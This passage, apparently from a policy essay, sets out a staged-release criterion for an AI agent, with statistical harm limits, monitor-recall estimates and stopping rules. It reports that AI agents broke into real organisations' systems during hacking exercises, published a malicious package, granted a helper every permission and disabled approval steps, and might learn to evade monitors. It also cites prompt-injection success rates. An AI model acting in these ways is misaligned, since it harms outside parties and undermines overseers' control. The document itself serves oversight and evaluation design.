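Foreign developers are harder to deal with because American rules may not bind them. A two-week delay may matter a great deal if the nearest rival is equally advanced, but hardly at all if it is months behind. The framework's exclusion of open models adds to the difficulty. If a downloadable model has the same dangerous ability, holding back a closed one protects fewer people, and the closed model's developer can use that to argue for weaker requirements, much as OpenAI's clause on rivals allows. A regulator could account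 for the open model by assessing how much risk the new release would add. It would also need to publish that comparison and use a fixed baseline.

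## A worked specification for a limited release

A usable criterion can fit on one page. In the example below, the developer, the agent and every threshold are invented. The agent handles email, files, bookings and payments for small firms. The developer has to decide whether to offer it to all the firms that now use a weaker one, which it would replace. The limited release lasts 60 days and covers 300,000 tasks.

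| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Population | 10,000 accounts, chosen at random from those using the current agent, with at most 60 tasks each |
| Comparator | Another 10,000 random accounts that keep the current agent |
| Benefit outcome | Share of tasks done correctly, with nothing to redo within seven days: at least 2 percentage points above the current agent |
| Main harm limit | Severe unauthorised actions: at most 1 in 50,000 tasks |
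| Second harm limit | Tasks falsely reported as finished: at most 0.5 percentage points above the current agent |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence (one-sided) that the agent meets each threshold |
| Horizon | 60 days, then 10 for follow-up; if the count is short of 300,000, the trial continues until day 90 at the latest |
| Version | One fixed model with fixed instructions, tools and permissions; any change except switching off a function restarts the count |
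| Stopping rule | A second severe action ends the trial; a single one that injures someone or breaks into an outsider's computers suspends it at once |
| Judge | An outside evaluator, appointed before the first day, with full access to the logs |
| Pass | All three thresholds met: access may widen to 100,000 accounts for six months, subject to renewal |
| Fail | Any threshold missed: no new accounts, and one retry with a changed agent |
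| Unclear | Evidence missing, such as lost logs: nobody joins, and the developer has 30 days to supply it before the result becomes a fail |

### Why these terms

A severe unauthorised action is one that the user did not authorise and that causes a loss of data, money or confidentiality which the user cannot fully reverse within a day. This definition is narrower than the one for level 3 flags in OpenAI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra. In one flagged case, Astra set up an hourly helper, gave it every available permission and turned off the approval step for each action. Under the definition used here, that would count only if the helper then caused such a loss. Astra received about one flag per 1,600 tasks, or nearly 190 in 300,000. A ceiling of 1 in 50,000 therefore makes sense only for a rarer and worse event. At that ceiling, a person who gives the agent five tasks every working day would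 experience a severe action about once in 40 years, and a firm with 40 such people would experience one about once a year.

The definition does not depend on what the agent believed, because the customer loses the files either way and beliefs are hard to establish. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic at first explained that the models had thought the targets were simulated, but after a closer study it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from what Claude said it believed. An automated reply does not count as authorisation. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra often asked for permission and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

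The main harm limit has no comparison group because the trial is too small to detect a difference in such a rare harm. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 50,000 would take almost 1.2 million tasks in each group. The benefit and the false reports are common enough to compare, so auditors check two random tasks from each account without knowing which agent did the work. They judge the work itself because users can reward flattery in their ratings. False reports have their own limit because a user who wrongly believes that a job is finished will not look for the damage.

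This combination of one required gain and several limits resembles Spotify's rule for deciding whether to ship a change. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) shows that when a product must pass every harm limit, a company need not tighten the significance level for those limits, because each extra limit makes a wrongful pass less likely. The company does need more data, because each extra limit also gives a good product another chance to fail.

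The stopping rule allows an early failure but never an early pass, so checking the count every day cannot help a bad agent pass. Staff at the developer can suspend the agent without waiting for the judge, because delay can cause harm, as it did when Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during one of the hacking exercises. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it.

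The judge needs more access than outside testers usually get. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, wrote about GPT-5.6 that ordinary testing before release cannot show whether a model is merely learning to evade its monitors, because that takes deep access to a company's internal systems. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. Anthropic has since given METR much wider access to investigate the break-ins, including access to confidential information from staff. That access lasts eight weeks at first, and both sides must agree to extend it. In this specification, the judge keeps its access until the verdict, whether or not the developer agrees.

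### The main harm limit in numbers

An agent exactly at the ceiling would cause six severe actions in 300,000 tasks on average. The actual number varies by chance, and if the events are independent it follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. The upper bound is the average at which so few events would occur only 5% of the time. For one observed event, it is the value of μ that solves

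e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.05

which is 4.74. The Particle Data Group (2026), which compiles reference data for physicists, tabulates these bounds.

| Severe actions observed | Upper bound on the average | Highest rate not ruled out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1 in 100,000 | Pass |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1 in about 63,000 | Pass |
| 2 | 6.30 | 1 in about 47,600 | Fail |

The agent therefore passes with no events or one. It fails with two, even though two events in 300,000 tasks is a rate of 1 in 150,000, three times better than the ceiling, because the developer has not shown that the agent is safe enough. Showing with the same confidence that it was too dangerous would take 11 events, according to McGill University's longer table. Any count from two to ten shows neither, and the agent fails because the specification places the burden of proof on the developer.

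### The price of a small rollout

This requirement is hard for a good agent to meet. The table shows how often agents of different quality would pass the main harm limit if the monitoring caught every event.

| True rate of severe actions | Average number in 300,000 tasks | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 6 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 20% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1.5 | 56% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 0.6 | 88% |

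An agent twice as safe as required would fail the test four times out of five. For it to pass 80% of the time, the developer would need to run about 970,000 tasks and allow up to 12 events. That would take more than six months at 5,000 tasks a day. Accepting 90% confidence instead would permit two events. The agent that is twice as safe would then pass 42% of the time, but an agent at the ceiling would pass 6% of the time.

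A trial of 300,000 tasks is reasonable only if earlier testing suggests that the agent is much safer than the ceiling. Suppose its true rate is 1 in 500,000, it reports its work as honestly as the current agent, and it does 74% of tasks correctly, compared with 70% for the current agent. If false reports occur in about 2% of tasks, the new agent would meet all three thresholds about 85% of the time. Auditing one task per account instead of two would reduce that to about two thirds. The second audit takes a lot of work, though. At five minutes a task, checking 40,000 tasks would take one person about two years.

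### Missed and repeated events

If the monitoring catches only some of the severe actions, the developer has to divide the upper bound by the share it catches. If it catches 80%, one observed event gives 4.74 ÷ 0.8 = 5.93, or 1 in about 50,600, and the agent narrowly passes. At 75%, the bound is 6.32, or 1 in about 47,400, and the agent fails. If the monitoring catches less than about 50%, the agent fails even with no observed events.

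The developer can estimate the share of severe actions that the monitors find by planting known ones in copies of the logs and counting how many are found. If the monitors find 80 of 100, the true share could still be about 72%, so it would not be safe to pass a release with one observed event. If they find 90, the true share is probably at least 84%. The specification requires 95% confidence that the share is at least 80%. Otherwise, the result counts as unclear.

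The planted cases have to be difficult. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a fourth break-in, which turned up later in logs the search had overlooked. It also found that one kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the victims as simulated. Customers' complaints can't replace planted cases. Anthropic tried to contact the first three victims, and neither of the two it reached had noticed the intrusion. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more encouraging because it includes no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitors or erased the evidence, though it can't include incidents that nobody discovered.

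Repeated events cause a different problem. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, four of which attacked the same organisation, so the rate was 1 in 47,000 by incident and 1 in 23,500 by run. The specification counts every affected task, because the ceiling is a rate per task. But if one user's unusual set-up tends to produce four severe actions, the six events expected at the ceiling would come from an average of 1.5 users. An agent at the ceiling would then pass 22% of the time instead of 2%, because the chance that the trial includes no such user is e^(−1.5).

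Spreading the tasks over 10,000 accounts and capping the number of tasks per account reduces this clustering. Accounts in the same firm may still share settings, so the sample should also include many firms. After a first event, the judge should rerun the same situation many times and look for other accounts with the same set-up. If the agent fails repeatedly in a common situation, a single observed event is no longer good evidence of a low rate, and the judge should suspend the trial.

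### Week three: an unforeseen harm

Suppose several dental clinics complain in week three. When users ask for the earliest appointment, the agent has been reserving slots at five clinics and cancelling four the night before. The users authorised the bookings and the agent reported them truthfully, so neither harm limit applies. The clinics are not customers, so nobody audits what happens to them.

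Developers should expect such surprises. Anthropic did not foresee the break-ins in its pre-release testing because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

The original thresholds all hold. The developer switches off bookings and records a dated amendment that excludes them from the wider release until a separate trial has measured late cancellations. The amendment only tightens the criterion, so it can take effect immediately. The judge checks that the agent is not still making bookings by emailing the clinics.

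If bookings were a tenth of all tasks, only 270,000 of the tasks up to day 60 would count. With monitoring that catches 80% of events, one severe action in 270,000 tasks would give a bound of about 1 in 45,500, which fails. The trial would then continue for another week, until it reached 300,000 counted tasks. The developer wrote this extension into the specification before the trial started, not after seeing the results.

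### Week five: a rival's wider release

In week five, a competitor offers a similar agent to everyone. Sixty days already looked slow compared with the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which was due to reach paying customers within days. The sales team now points out that their own agent has handled 175,000 tasks without a severe action. If the monitors caught every severe action, the upper bound on the rate would be about 1 in 58,000 tasks, which is already within the limit.

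With monitors that catch 80%, however, the bound is about 1 in 46,700, which is still too high. The audits are also incomplete. The competitor's launch has not changed how often this agent destroys customers' files, so the harm limits and the date stay as they are.

A better argument for hurrying is that the rival's agent may be less safe. If it causes a severe action in 1 in 10,000 tasks, every million tasks that move to it will produce about 100 severe actions, compared with 20 from an agent at the ceiling. Delay would then harm customers. But to make this argument, the developer would have to know both the rival's rate and its own, which the trial is meant to establish. If it has good evidence on both, it can propose a shorter trial for the next release.

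The rival's launch does affect the comparison with the current agent. If users in both groups give their hardest tasks to the rival, the remaining tasks may be easy enough for either agent, and the measured benefit will shrink. The judge should report results from before and after the launch separately. The threshold stays at two percentage points, even though the new agent may now miss it for reasons unrelated to its quality.

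### Week six: a model update

At the end of week six, after 210,000 tasks, the developer wants to install a newer model. Those tasks were done by the old model, so they can't establish how the new one will behave. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reported that the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, although still rarely. Updates can also improve behavior. In Anthropic's reconstruction of a failed hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 30%.

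The specification fixes the instructions and permissions as well as the model, because changes to the instructions can matter as much as changes to the model. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, telling GPT-5.6 Sol when to ask for confirmation cut its rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%.

The developer can finish the trial with the old model, release that version if it passes, and test the new one separately. If it switches now, the count returns to zero. Only 90,000 tasks would remain before day 60, and even if none of them involved a severe action, the true rate could still be 1 in 30,000. The specification should therefore allow a shorter second count of 187,500 tasks with no severe actions. This takes about 38 days and ends on day 80. With monitoring that catches 80% of events, it gives the same 95% confidence, but an agent with a true rate of 1 in 500,000 would pass only about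 74% of the time.

Any restart uses up the one retry, and the judge publishes the events from the abandoned count. Otherwise a developer with one severe action on its record could erase it by changing a line of the instructions. With the same monitoring in both trials, even one retry raises the chance that an agent at the ceiling passes from about 5% to about 9%.

Freezing the version creates a problem when an update repairs a security flaw. The developer should install the repair immediately and restart the count, but it will be tempted to wait. Rerunning past tasks with both versions, as OpenAI did for Astra, can show whether common faults have become more frequent, but it cannot justify keeping the old count. An agent whose rate of severe actions was at the ceiling would take only about one such action in OpenAI's 54,218 tasks, too few to show that the two versions are equally safe.

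### Misuse and other rare disasters

A pass would provide very little evidence about catastrophic misuse. If one task in 100 million led to a disaster, there would be a 0.3% chance of a disaster in 300,000 tasks, but a service handling 10 million tasks a day would have one about every ten days.

Ordinary customers' tasks would not reveal how often prompt injections succeed, so the developer needs adversarial tests in which attackers get many attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' defences, tried 1,810 prompt injections. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

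Researchers can also forecast some rare failures from smaller samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each question in a small set was to draw a dangerous answer, even when the model usually refused. They then used the riskiest questions to predict how risky the worst question in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. In their main misuse tests, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. It also assumes that later questions are of the same kind as the earlier ones and that attackers do not adapt, so it can't predict a new type of jailbreak.

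The developer should therefore set a separate misuse criterion based on such tests, and the agent should meet it before any of the 10,000 accounts gets access. Sixty days without an incident would not be a reason to relax it.
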